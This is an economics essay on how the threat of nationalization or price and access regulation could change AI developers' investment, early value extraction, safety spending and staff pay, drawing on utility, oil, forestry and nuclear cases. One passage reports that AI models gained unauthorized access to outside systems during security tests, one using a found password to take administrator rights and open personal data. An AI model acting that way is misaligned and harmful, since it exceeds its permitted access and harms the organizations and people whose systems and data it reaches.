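American courts have long required utility regulators to allow a fair return, but a regulator can still refuse to pay for spending it considers imprudent. In the 1970s, American utilities began building many nuclear plants because they expected high oil prices and fast-growing demand. Neither lasted, and many plants went far over budget. Regulators then let the utilities recover only part of the cost. According to research by Thomas Lyon and John Mayo, cited in *Regulating Infrastructure* (Guthrie, 2005), regulators disallowed about $19 billion, and utilities cancelled many of the further nuclear plants they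 had planned.

The cancellations fit the theory of hold-up, but the weak demand that made the first plants look wasteful also removed much of the reason to build more. A refusal is also not always a broken promise, since a regulator that pays for any mistake gives companies no reason to avoid them. If other owners see the refusal as a penalty for bad management, well-run companies can keep investing as before, but if they think the regulator would have found fault with any expensive plant, they all have reason to cut back.

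### When companies have to share their networks

Regulators can also reduce a company's returns by making it lease its network to competitors. European governments did this to former telephone monopolies to bring in competition. Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, studied the effect on investment by more than 70 operators in 20 EU countries over ten years. They scored each country by the number of legal measures that gave competitors access. Because investment can also influence the rules, they used party politics and the rules in similar EU countries to isolate changes in regulation that investment had not caused.

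They estimated that raising the score by half a point, about the average change in the older EU members between 1997 and 2002, reduced the former monopolies' infrastructure by 47% in the long run. Competitors' combined infrastructure grew by 96%, though each competitor tended to build less. Since the former monopolies owned much more to begin with, total infrastructure fell by €16.4 billion, or almost 23%.

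The size of this loss is doubtful. Grajek and Röller read changes in logarithms directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. An exact conversion gives a loss of about 37% for the former monopolies and a gain of about 160% for competitors. At the same average network sizes, the net loss would be roughly €3 billion. The direction of the effect is uncertain too, because the study found no significant effect on investment before it corrected for two-way causation. Deutsche Telekom, a former monopoly, funded the research. The study also leaves out consumer prices, so customers may have gained from the rules even if companies built less.

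Grajek and Röller also found evidence of hold-up, with regulators making access easier after the former monopolies had invested. A company that foresaw this had a reason to build less. Grajek and Röller estimate that doubling a company's network raised the access score by about 0.11 points, roughly a fifth of the half-point reform.

American regulators reversed some of their access rules because of this concern. From 1996, local telephone companies had to lease their lines to competitors. Guthrie reports that the prices were widely thought to make leasing more profitable than building. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission exempted new fiber-optic networks, and in March 2004 a federal appeals court upheld the exemption. That July, Verizon announced a new fiber network, and three days later AT&T said it would stop competing for residential customers. Verizon also faced competition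 from cable television companies, so the exemption may only partly explain its decision to build. Exempting new assets encourages investment only if owners believe the exemption will last after the assets are in place.

### A guaranteed return and its cost

Britain's main protection against regulatory hold-up is the regulated asset base, a running total of the money investors have put into a network and not yet recovered. The regulator adds approved investment, subtracts depreciation, and sets prices to provide

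allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + allowed return × asset base

For the $1 billion network, with even depreciation over 25 years and a 7% return, this gives $60 million + $40 million + $70 million, or $170 million in the first year. The payments then fall as the asset base shrinks. If the company spends another $50 million with the regulator's approval, the base rises by that amount and the company earns the money back over time, with a return. The rule meets the investment condition because it protects each additional dollar of approved spending.

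Stern's *Role of the Regulatory Asset Base as an Instrument of Regulatory Commitment* (2013) concludes that using a regulatory asset base has given investors in Britain, Australia and some other countries considerable protection against retrospective "asset taking". But the quality of the process varies by country, and credit ratings and share prices seem to reflect this.

A guaranteed return can also encourage companies to spend too much on capital, an effect Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described in 1962. Suppose investors require a 6% return but the regulator allows 7%. The company can do a job with $100 million of very long-lasting equipment or with staff who cost $5.5 million a year. Staff are cheaper, because the equipment costs $6 million a year in returns investors could have earned elsewhere. But the regulator lets the company charge customers $7 million a year for the equipment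 and only $5.5 million for the staff, so the owners gain $1 million a year by choosing the equipment and nothing by choosing the staff. They therefore act as if capital were cheaper than it is, whereas the shareholders in Grout's model act as if it were more expensive.

If the regulator allows less than 6%, the bias reverses and the company avoids equipment even where it is the cheaper choice. Regulators can only estimate the return investors require, so they may err in either direction. Guthrie also points out that the Averch–Johnson model caps the return a company actually earns, whereas real regulators set prices that stay in place until the next hearing. Between hearings, the company keeps some of what it saves, which gives it a reason not to waste money.

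Newer evidence suggests that regulated companies can still invest too little. *Dynamic Natural Monopoly Regulation* estimates a model of electricity distribution and finds that companies underinvest in equipment that would reduce power outages. More conservative regulators allow higher returns, which reduces the underinvestment, but the companies they oversee also lose more electricity, a sign of weaker cost control.

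Government guarantees can also spread across an industry. Oxera's *Briefing paper on regulating for investment and growth* (2026) quotes Helm's complaint that in British electricity, "Every party wants government-backed contracts." Helm argues that the government has become the central buyer in a market that privatization's supporters had hoped would be competitive.

### Access, approval, exports and prices in AI

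A government could reduce an AI developer's returns without owning it in four main ways:

- **Compelled access.** The cost to the owners depends on the price. An order to serve the armed forces first, at the normal rate, takes little from them beyond the freedom to refuse. An order to supply the state or rival companies at running cost would resemble the European access rules. If the developer's chips were already fully booked, it would also lose the paying customers it had to turn away.
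- **Release approval.** Suppose a model costs $4 billion to train and earns $500 million a month above its running costs for a year, until a newer rival replaces it. Its owners expect $6 billion. A three-month wait for approval reduces this to $4.5 billion, and a wait of more than four months turns the project into a loss. A review that runs alongside the developer's own testing need not cost anything.
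- **Export orders.** An order like the one in June 2026 destroys foreign revenue without transferring it to the government. Officials therefore have no financial reason to issue one, but the owners lose the money all the same.
- **Price limits.** These come closest to utility hold-up. A limit that covered the cost of running a model but not of training it would leave the developer willing to sell the current model and unwilling to pay for the next.

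Let q be the chance of such a measure and t the share of the firm's value it would remove. Without compensation, owners invest until (1 − q × t) × V′ = 1. A 30% chance of losing 40% of the value therefore has the same effect on investment as a 12% chance of an uncompensated takeover. In the earlier example, where value grows with the square root of investment, either risk would reduce investment by 23%. Owners may have more to fear from ordinary regulation than from nationalization if they think regulation is much more likely.

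### Where AI developers differ from utilities

No American regulator sets AI prices, so a developer can charge what customers will pay and use profits from successful models to cover failures. It also sells abroad, and its chips are useful to other companies. By Spiller's criteria, the developer is therefore less exposed to regulators taking its returns than an electricity company is, at least while exports remain legal.

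The short life of AI models gives developers further protection, because the effects show quickly if they stop investing. A regulator can benefit from low prices on a cable network for decades, but not on a model that will soon be out of date. Data center owners have less of this protection.

Competition between developers weakens the case for price limits, because rivals keep prices down without a regulator. But it also makes a developer's threat to stop investing much less effective, because the country still gets new models if officials mistreat one developer while others keep investing. Measures that apply to every developer at once would put more of the country's future models at risk.

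Competition also makes a regulated asset base harder to use. It works for an electricity network because customers can't switch to another one, so the regulator can set a price that recovers the money. If a developer had to recover a $4 billion training run within a year, and a competitor offered a better model for less, customers would leave and the developer would not get the promised revenue. To guarantee the return, the government would have to buy the service itself or cover the shortfall from taxes. It would also have to decide which failed training runs were prudent, with much less experience than the regulators who judged nuclear plants.

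## Taking value out early

Before a takeover, owners who fear losing a firm can also try value extraction, which means turning the firm's worth into cash or other assets they can keep. An oil company might pump a field faster, and an AI developer might release a model before it is finished or pay its shareholders a large dividend.

### Why an owner would empty a mine faster

If the owner of an oil field sells a barrel today, the money can earn 5% a year in the bank. Leaving the barrel in the ground makes sense only if the owner expects its price to rise at least that fast, as the economist Harold Hotelling reasoned in 1931. In 1975 Ngo Van Long added the risk of nationalization, which works like a higher interest rate, so the price has to rise faster to make waiting worthwhile. Owners therefore sell more now, and because the field holds a fixed amount, they have less to sell later.

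The effect can be large. Suppose that extraction costs nothing, interest is 4%, and a 1% rise in the price reduces sales by 2%. Owners who face no risk of a takeover then sell oil at a rate of 8% of their remaining reserves a year. Owners who face a 10% yearly risk of a takeover without compensation sell at a rate of 28%. After about six years, threatened owners who still have their fields produce less than safe owners would, because they have so little oil left.

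In 1994 the economists Kai Konrad, Trond Olsen and Ronnie Schöb showed that Long's result depends on the owners having somewhere safer to put the money. If the government is as likely to take their bank accounts as their oil, they gain nothing by selling faster, so they extract the oil at the efficient pace. But they save less, since the state can't take money they have already spent.

Shareholders in an American AI developer can usually make their money safer by having the company pay it out before a state takeover. A government that takes over the company to control a model also gets the company's cash, whereas it has no need for the shareholders' own savings.

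### Releasing a model now or next year

Suppose a developer can release a model now and earn $10 billion, or improve it for a year and earn $11.5 billion. With interest at 5%, $11.5 billion next year is worth $10.95 billion today, so the owners should wait. If h is the chance of an unpaid takeover during the year, waiting is worth

(1 − h) × 11.5 / 1.05

This falls below $10 billion once h passes 8.7%. If the state would pay half of what the improved model is worth, the owners can tolerate twice the risk, about 17.4%. If it would pay the full value, they should wait no matter how likely a takeover is.

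| Chance of a takeover during the year | Value of waiting if the state pays nothing ($bn) | Value of waiting if the state pays half ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.95 | 10.95 |
| 5% | 10.40 | 10.68 |
| 10% | 9.86 | 10.40 |
| 20% | 8.76 | 9.86 |

These figures assume that the owners receive the $10 billion as soon as the company earns it. If the company keeps the money, it will have $10.5 billion after a year, but the owners will lose that too in an unpaid takeover. Delaying the release would leave them with $11.5 billion at the same risk, so it is better at any level of h. Releasing the model early therefore protects the owners only if the company also pays out the proceeds, which a developer that spends all its revenue on the next model cannot do.

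When the owners release a model can also change the risk. If another year of work would take the model past a capability threshold and raise h from 3% to 12%, they should release the weaker model now. But a release can also draw officials' attention to what the model can do. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 applied to models that Anthropic had already put on sale.

A model also differs from a barrel of oil because the developer can often sell it now and release an improved version later. Models lose value quickly, so developers already have strong reasons to hurry, and fear of a takeover may not speed up their releases by much. If it does, developers may spend less time on safety testing.

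### When risk slows extraction down

Taking value out can require putting more money in first. Bohn and Deacon use this to explain why insecure ownership was associated with faster loss of forests but slower production of oil. Farzin (1984), in *The Effect of the Discount Rate on Depletion of Exhaustible Resources*, argued more generally that a higher discount rate, which gives future income less weight, does not always speed up depletion, partly because the outcome depends on how much capital extraction needs. A higher rate makes the minerals left in the ground less valuable, but it also makes the equipment to extract them more expensive. Stollery (1990), in *The discount rate and resource extraction*, simulated these opposing effects for copper and coal.

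An AI developer needs computing power to sell a model to more customers. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and will earn $1.2 billion a year for 15 years. At 5% interest, that income is worth about $12.5 billion today, so the project is profitable. A 5% yearly chance of an unpaid takeover reduces that value to about $8.9 billion, which is less than the data center costs, so the owners will not build it. A developer might therefore release its model early and still sell less of it, because it lacks the chips to serve everyone who wants it. Takeover risk is most likely to lead a developer to take value out early when the chips are already in place or can be rented for short periods.

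### Evidence from woodpeckers and oil

Some of the clearest evidence of early extraction comes from the pine forests of North Carolina. Under the Endangered Species Act, the government could forbid landowners to cut trees that red-cockaded woodpeckers lived in, without compensating them. A single colony could cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber. The birds nest in old pines, and the restriction applied only once they had arrived, so an owner could legally avoid it by cutting the trees young.

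Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, examined 1,199 forest plots between 1984 and 1990 and used the number of nearby woodpecker colonies to measure each owner's risk of restrictions under the Act. After controlling for timber value and land quality, they predicted a 44.1% chance that a stand of 50-year-old trees would be cut if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were many. Owners in areas with many colonies also cut their trees about three years younger. Lueck and Michael think that a few owners probably made large changes while most made none. One of those few, Ben Cone, began cutting his trees when they were 40 years old instead of 80.

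The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate that counts only colonies within five miles, where the threat should be greatest, is not statistically significant. Lueck and Michael (2004) later found little sign of early cutting in the 1990s. By then the government had drafted guidelines that roughly halved the land an owner had to protect for each colony. From 1995 it also promised owners who protected their existing birds that they would face no further restrictions. These changes may have removed much of the reason to cut early, but the study does not establish that they did.

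Announcing a rule before it takes effect can set off a rush to act first. In spring 1999, North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands. Within a few months, according to a newspaper account that Lueck and Michael cite, landowners had developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland as they normally did in a year. A government that announced a takeover trigger well before it applied could give AI owners a similar opportunity to take value out.

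The evidence from oil is weaker. Merrill and Orlando (2020), in *Oil at risk*, studied nine state oil companies in the Middle East and North Africa from 1996 to 2014. Oil production was about 0.25% higher six to fifteen months after each additional violent attack in a country, and nearly 2% higher after each attack on a government institution. Merrill and Orlando conclude that the companies pumped faster because they feared losing the oil. Some of these states held large investments abroad, so they had the safer alternative that Long's result requires.

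But the companies belonged to the state, and the threat was political violence, which can raise production for other reasons, such as a government's need for money. Iraq also accounts for more than four-fifths of the attacks in the data, and its oil industry was recovering from war and sanctions for much of the period. The result held when Merrill and Orlando allowed for the war in Iraq, but it is still weak evidence of how private owners behave when they expect a lawful takeover.

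### When owners profit from ruining a firm

Owners who fear a takeover want to take out what their firm is worth. Under some conditions, they can take out more than that and leave the losses to the state. Akerlof and Romer (1993) call this looting and use it to explain the collapse of many American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in the 1980s. The government insured the thrifts' deposits, so savers kept depositing money however badly the thrifts were run.

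In the simplest version of their model, the owners compare the firm's true worth, V, with the most they can pay themselves, M. If M is below V, they run the firm well because they keep its future profits. If M is above V, they pay themselves M and let the firm go bankrupt. Suppose a thrift is worth $10 million after its debts and the owners can pay themselves $15 million by taking in more insured deposits. They gain $5 million by bankrupting a healthy thrift, and the government has to repay the depositors.

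The damage can be much larger than the owners' gain, because owners who plan to default no longer care about later losses. Some thrifts lent property developers enough to cover the first few years of interest on the same loans. The thrifts recorded this interest as profit, which their owners could take out before the project failed. Some of the finished buildings in Texas were so poor that they were bulldozed.

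Looting differs from reckless gambling because gamblers want the firm to succeed, so they have reason to check their borrowers and control costs. Akerlof and Romer point out that many thrifts did not have borrowers fill out loan applications, which makes sense only if the owners expected someone else to bear the losses.

Looting requires a lender that keeps supplying money on bad terms, usually because the government guarantees the debt. Private lenders who lose money this way learn to demand collateral or limits on dividends. The owners also need weak accounting rules, lax supervision or low penalties to take the money out and keep it. Looting is easier when one person or company controls the firm. In the 1980s, regulators began to allow thrifts to have a single owner. Managers of thrifts with many small shareholders had less reason to loot, since they wanted to keep their jobs and reputations.

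AI developers do not currently meet the main condition for taking value out early, because the government does not guarantee their debts. A rescue that guaranteed a failing lab's loans and computing contracts could change that, unless the government also limited what the owners could take out.

Without a guarantee, the owners' gain from extraction depends on marginal compensation, C′. A dollar left in the firm is worth

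(1 − p) + p × C′

to them. If p is 20% and C′ is 50 cents, the dollar is worth 90 cents. Taking it out pays only if taxes, fees and lost business cost less than 10 cents. If the state would pay a fixed price whatever the firm contained, the owners could afford to lose up to 20 cents. If it would pay full value for every dollar they left in the firm, they would have no reason to take any out.

### What extraction would look like in an AI firm

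Every form of extraction open to an AI developer also has ordinary business reasons, so the action alone proves little.

| What the developer or its insiders do | Ordinary reasons | Evidence of fear of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model early | A rival's launch or a need for revenue | The company brings the date forward after takeover news, leaves profitable improvements unfinished and pays out the proceeds |
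| Cut long-term research | Failed projects or a shortage of cash or chips | The company can afford the research but drops only projects that would pay off after the expected takeover |
| Pay dividends or buy back shares | More cash than good projects | The company borrows or sells assets to make the payment while turning down profitable projects |
| Sell their own shares | Tax bills, large purchases or a wish to spread risk | Executives who deal with officials sell far more than usual, outside any plan they set in advance |
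| License or move model weights and staff to another entity or country | Foreign customers, local data rules or recruitment | The recipient has the same owners, pays little and gets everything it needs to carry on alone |

A payout that coincides with a takeover law may have another cause. In 1882 the equipment maker Anglo-American Brush paid its special dividend in the month that Parliament passed the Electric Lighting Act, but the Act's purchase clause did not apply to the company. Comparing companies would give better evidence than timing. If fear of a takeover leads developers to take value out early, those most exposed should do so first, while similar companies with less to fear carry on as before.

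When insiders sell shares, no money leaves the company. The sale passes the risk to the buyer, so insiders gain by selling only if the buyer is less worried than they are or better able to bear the loss. When the company issues new shares, it raises money and so adds to what the state could take. The public listings and staff share sales of 2026 can be explained without any expectation of a takeover, because developers need capital for chips and training, and many employees have most of their wealth in one company's stock.

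Moving assets to a related company is harder to judge because outsiders may not know what they are worth. In 1988 the parent company of a Texas thrift traded it a group of businesses for real estate. Regulators approved the deal because an investment bank had valued the businesses at $140.6 million. Akerlof and Romer report that by 1990 the businesses were clearly worth less than nothing. A license to an unreleased AI model would be at least as hard to price. Sending the weights abroad could also increase the risk of a takeover, if officials saw it as an attempt to put the model beyond their reach.

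None of the AI disputes, deals and share sales of 2026 discussed so far is a documented case of a developer taking value out because it expected a takeover. This is weak evidence that no developer has done so, since owners with that motive would have good reason to hide it. Record capital spending at Google and Meta suggests that they are not running down their AI businesses.

One prominent proposal would have owners give value to the state instead. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that President Trump was open to partial government ownership of AI companies in June 2026. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reports that the following month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies should each give the government a 5% stake.

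Such a gift could make financial sense if it made a full takeover much less likely. Suppose a firm is worth $100 billion and faces a 20% chance of a takeover that pays its owners half that value. On average, the owners would end up with $90 billion. If they give away 5% of the shares, they gain only if the chance of a takeover falls below about 10.5%.

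## What happens to safety spending

Owners can also try to make a takeover less likely by preventing accidents that might provoke one. Safety spending is the money, computing power and staff time a developer uses to prevent harm from its models, including the cost of security and delayed releases. Expecting a takeover can lead owners to cut or raise this spending, depending on what would trigger the takeover and what the state would pay.

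### Benefits and harms that come after the takeover

Some safety work benefits a developer's owners within months. For example, a test that finds a serious flaw before release can save the developer from withdrawing the model. Other work, such as research on controlling models that nobody has built yet, takes years to benefit them. If the state takes over the developer in the meantime and pays nothing for that research, the owners lose the benefit.

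Owners also escape the cost of accidents that happen after a takeover. Suppose that skipping a security upgrade saves $30 million today but creates a 2% chance of a $2 billion damages claim in a few years. The expected claim is $40 million, so owners who will still have the firm pay for the upgrade. If they see a 50% chance that the state will own the firm by then, their expected cost is only $20 million, and they skip the upgrade even though the danger to the public is the same.

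The state can correct this by deducting expected claims from the purchase price, so that the owners bear the full $40 million again. Britain's 2026 steel law does something similar for environmental and safety liabilities. A valuer can have the ground under a steelworks tested for contamination, but would find it much harder to price the chance that an AI model will help someone build a weapon, or to credit the owners for research that has reduced that chance.

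### A $100 million safety program

Suppose a program costs $100 million and has an early benefit, E, and a late benefit, L, that arrives after a possible takeover. Let m be the share of the late benefit that the state would pay for, and d the amount by which the program lowers the takeover probability. If p is the probability that remains, the program is worth

E + (1 − p) × L + p × m × L + d × (V − C)

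to the owners. The last term is the reward for making a takeover less likely: the fall in probability times the uncompensated loss.

In this invented example, the firm is worth $10 billion and each benefit is $40 million. The probability of a takeover is 50% with the program and, in the last three rows of the table, 51% without it. The state pays the same share of the program's late benefit as of the firm's value.

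| Situation | Early benefit ($m) | Late benefit to owners ($m) | Reward for lowering p ($m) | Total ($m) | Do owners fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover risk | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 | No |
| Program does not affect p, state pays nothing | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 | No |
| Program lowers p by one point, state pays nothing | 40 | 20 | 100 | 160 | Yes |
| Program lowers p by one point, state pays half | 40 | 30 | 50 | 120 | Yes |
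| Program lowers p by one point, state pays in full | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 | No |

The owners fund the safety program only because they fear a takeover without compensation, and would reject it if their ownership were secure. In this example, they stop funding it once they expect compensation above 75% of the firm's value. Better compensation therefore encourages ordinary investment but can discourage safety spending if accidents would prompt the takeover.

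Expecting the state to overpay is worse for safety. If the state would pay $12 billion for the $10 billion firm, an accident that led to a takeover would make the owners richer, and the reward for preventing it would become a $20 million penalty. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes a related problem called charity hazard, in which the prospect of a government bailout limits a firm's potential losses and so weakens its reason to be careful.

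A government could pay fairly and still give the firm some reward for safety spending by reducing the price only when the firm's own negligence caused the takeover. In the example, a $2 billion deduction would be just enough. The one-point fall in probability would then be worth $20 million, which brings the program's value up to its cost. But the firm would also have more reason to hide its negligence.

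The sums are much larger for a real frontier developer. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro 2026) gives Anthropic's target valuation for its share offering as $1.4 trillion. If the state would pay half of that, lowering p by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth $70 million to the shareholders. But nobody can measure so small a change, so a manager would have to guess to justify a safety budget this way.

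The people in charge would also lose control, as well as money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of its board. A separate company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. The shares that carry these powers have no claim on profits. Porcaro suggests that the government might seize only those shares, pay far less than $1.4 trillion, and leave ordinary shareholders with a weak case for compensation. Even if the government paid everyone in full, the founders and trustees would lose control of the models. If they think the government would handle the models less carefully, they have a reason to prevent a takeover no matter how much it pays.

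### Why the trigger matters

The reward in the example exists only because accidents make a takeover more likely. Suppose instead that the state takes over any firm whose model reaches a certain capability, however safe the model is. The program then leaves p unchanged and is worth $60 million, so the owners drop it. They can still lower p by staying below the threshold, but they get no reward for making a more capable model safe.

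Some safety work could even make a takeover more likely. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, which may bring it closer to the threshold. Tests for dangerous abilities can provide evidence that a model has crossed it. If the program raised p by half a percentage point, the owners would lose another $50 million on average, and the program would be worth only about $10 million to them.

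When an accident triggers a takeover, developers may share the consequences. Trout expects an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, to damage the whole industry's reputation. Suppose four developers would each lose $10 billion in a takeover, and one developer's safety program would lower the risk for all of them by one percentage point. The lower risk is worth $400 million to the four together, but the developer that pays for the program counts only its own $100 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $200 million on the program, even though all four would gain if they split the cost.

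Nobody knows how bad an accident would have to be to trigger a takeover. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. No takeover followed, so preventing incidents of this size may do little to lower p, although a pattern of them could make officials less patient after a larger one.

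Safety measures can make a takeover more likely if the trigger is political. Anthropic's limits on military use provoked the Pentagon's threat in February. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors its views on safety could also bring heavier scrutiny and "disproportionate regulatory action". Technical work may not help much against such hostility. After the Commerce Department's order in June, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it. That same weekend, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth celebrated the Pentagon's decision to throw the company out "forever" (Fortune, 2026).

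### Nuclear plants after their sale

The closest evidence on ownership and dangerous technology comes from American nuclear power. When electricity markets opened to competition around 2000, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs, while the buyers had to sell at market prices. Some policymakers feared the buyers would neglect safety to save money.

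*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the sold reactors with those the utilities kept, before and after the sales, and found that safety had improved at the sold ones. They had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The sold reactors also produced more electricity. In a summary of the research, Hausman (2014) explains that a reactor costs little to run once it exists, so its owner loses a lot of profit when an accident shuts it down. A utility whose prices followed its costs stood to lose less from a shutdown.

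The improvement is uncertain, because unsafe events are rare and the estimates are imprecise. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) studied emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems in the data and methods of this research. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Neither study reports that safety got worse, but they couldn't directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, the risk that matters most for both reactors and AI.

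The sales also moved in the opposite direction from a state takeover, because they transferred reactors to owners who could keep the profits from running them well. Price rules changed at the same time, so the effect of ownership alone is unclear. The reactor owners also did not face the threat of a takeover that better safety might prevent. Hausman qualifies the findings by warning that an owner whose plant is about to close might skip repairs, because there would be no future profits to protect. An AI developer expecting a takeover without compensation would be in a similar position, but the study did not test whether owners facing closure skip repairs.

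Hausman's explanation also depends on a strong regulator that can shut an unsafe plant. The owner then loses money soon after a failure, so preventing one pays off early, even if the state later takes over the plant. The June order showed that Washington can also shut down an AI model. But that power would reward safety only if officials could tell dangerous models from safe ones, and dozens of security executives thought officials had misjudged this one.

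### Maintenance near the end of a contract

French towns often hire private companies to run their water supply under contracts that end on a known date. A water pipe lasts about 50 years on average, and any new pipe belongs to the town as soon as the company lays it. The company could in principle receive compensation for pipes it has not yet paid off. But most of the network is underground, so neither the town nor a court can easily check which pipes the company has replaced or what condition the network is in. A company near the end of its contract therefore has reason not to replace old pipes.

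In *Partenariats public-privé et investissements de fin de contrat*, Chong and Huet (2009) studied 2001 data on 5,000 French municipalities. They found that towns paid for a growing share of the investment as the end of the contract approached, and concluded that the towns were covering what the companies no longer wanted to spend. The evidence is indirect, as they acknowledge, because it shows who paid, not which pipes went unrepaired.

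Train companies in Britain seem to have behaved differently. Chong and Huet cite research by Luisa Affuso and David Newbery, who found that the companies tended to invest more near the end of their contracts. They may have wanted to impress the authority that would choose the next operator, or to make themselves harder to replace. An AI developer that hopes to persuade officials to leave it in private hands has a similar motive. It would have more reason to spend on safety work that officials can see, such as published tests and outside audits, than on work they can't easily see, such as careful checks on models that only its own staff use.

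A more recent case comes from Britain's private finance initiative, under which companies built or maintained schools and hospitals in return for regular payments over several decades. Building's *PFI* describes a company that maintained 88 schools in Stoke-on-Trent and went into voluntary liquidation in December 2025 with repairs unfinished. The council had to spend about £3.5 million on those repairs, less than 1% of the more than £400 million it had paid the company over the life of the contract. One failed contractor does not establish that the approaching end of the contract caused the neglect.

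World Bank guidance recommends contract terms for the handover, because a contractor gains nothing from maintenance that will benefit only its successor. It also warns that a contractor with little of its own money at stake may walk away rather than pay for expensive repairs. A handover clause for a school can require a watertight roof, but for an AI developer, the parties would have to agree on how safe its models and how strong its security had to be at the transfer, and on who would test them.

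These cases fit AI better than the nuclear sales do in that the owners know they may lose the business. But poor maintenance mainly harms the next operator and its customers, whereas an AI accident could harm people who have never used the model. Maintaining the pipes well also doesn't change a contract's end date, while preventing AI accidents might make a takeover less likely. The cases therefore support the claim that owners neglect work whose benefits come late, but not the claim that fear of a takeover makes them spend more on preventing accidents.

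### What drives safety spending at AI developers

Developers have another reason to spend on safety, which is the fear of having to pay for the harm they cause. This fear has limits, because a firm cannot pay more than it has. In 2025 Trout, who works at an AI insurance company, asked whether developers could survive a $20 billion claim, which is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon easily could, but Trout thought that many smaller developers would go bankrupt, with Anthropic a possible exception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, so it could now pay such a claim in full.

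A larger disaster could still bankrupt the firm. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. If an accident makes the shares worthless, the owners have nothing more to lose from a takeover, so the threat of one gives them no further reason to prevent such an accident. The threat adds the most incentive to prevent accidents that are serious enough to bring in the government but not large enough to ruin the firm.

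Customers reward some kinds of safety. Businesses want reliable products, and according to Trout, sellers practically need liability and cyber insurance to sell AI to them. But ordinary policies exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear harm and critical infrastructure failures. Market pressure is also weakest where the victims are not customers. A developer may therefore spend too little on preventing a disaster, even if it spends heavily on preventing wrong answers. Trout adds that safety research has high initial costs and that rivals can use the results, which discourages each developer from paying for it.

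Laws have begun to require some of this work. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *From Principles to Rules*). California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. A similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A fine of that size would hardly affect a firm's decision to fund a $100 million program. The reporting rules may matter more, because they make it riskier for a firm to lower p by hiding accidents instead of preventing them.

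Schuett and colleagues recount that several developers also made voluntary safety commitments to the government after hearings in Congress and a meeting at the White House in 2023. The White House accord of September 2026 added promises about internal controls and outside auditors. A developer that breaks such a promise may face no legal penalty, but it could lose the trust of officials who are deciding whether to give it orders or let it carry on.

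Leaders and staff at AI developers who fear that AI could destroy humanity also have a reason to spend on safety that does not depend on who will own the firm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of this outcome at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan, and the company acknowledges that some of its employees share the concern. Anthropic's legal form also gives its directors room to act on such beliefs. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

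Competition works against all of these. Anthropic says its success depends largely on having the best models, and admits that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mills expects pressure from stock market investors to make this conflict worse. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down in its prospectus how willing it is to bear real costs for safety, and interprets the company as unwilling to slow the most advanced development unless the rest of the industry does too.

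This research does not identify fear of nationalization as a reason for safety spending. Trout lists competition, financial distress and the hope of a bailout among the things that distort how much care firms take, but not the fear of a state takeover. Anthropic's prospectus mentions possible nationalization, but this does not show that the company spends money to reduce that risk. Porcaro thinks the prospectus may also omit the narrower risk that the government could seize control cheaply.

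Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, even though dropping them would probably have made government intervention less likely. This suggests that other motives can outweigh a firm's wish to avoid intervention.

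## Staff: shares, recruitment and who stays

An AI developer's researchers and engineers can lose a lot of money in a state takeover, and unlike a data center, they can leave. Losing skilled staff can hurt an oil company too. Venezuela's state oil company dismissed about 18,000 employees after a strike in 2002–03, and by most outside estimates its output never returned to the earlier level. But an oil company that loses its engineers still has its wells, and it can hire people who learned the same trade elsewhere. AI has no settled methods for replacements to learn. jhallard describes labs where experiments succeed for reasons nobody can explain, and where a researcher in the top 1% may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th percentile.

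Much of that pay is stock, so a takeover threatens the staff's savings as well as their jobs. Recruits who expect a takeover have reason to ask for different terms, and those terms affect how many would stay afterwards.

### What a takeover does to a stock grant

Employees usually have to earn their stock over several years, a process called vesting. The most common form is the restricted stock unit (RSU), a company's promise to give an employee a share on a later date if they still work there. Some employees have options instead, which let them buy shares at a fixed price. In *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), written for the company's staff, the wealth adviser Aspiriant says that an employee may hold RSUs, options, shares or a mixture, depending on their role, length of service and grant documents.

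Suppose an engineer is due $1 million of stock at the end of each of four years, the hazard rate of a takeover is 5% a year, and a takeover cancels whatever has not vested. The first payment has a 95% chance of arriving, the second 90.25%, and the fourth only 81%. Added together, and before any discount for waiting, the grant is worth

$1m × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴) ≈ $3.52m

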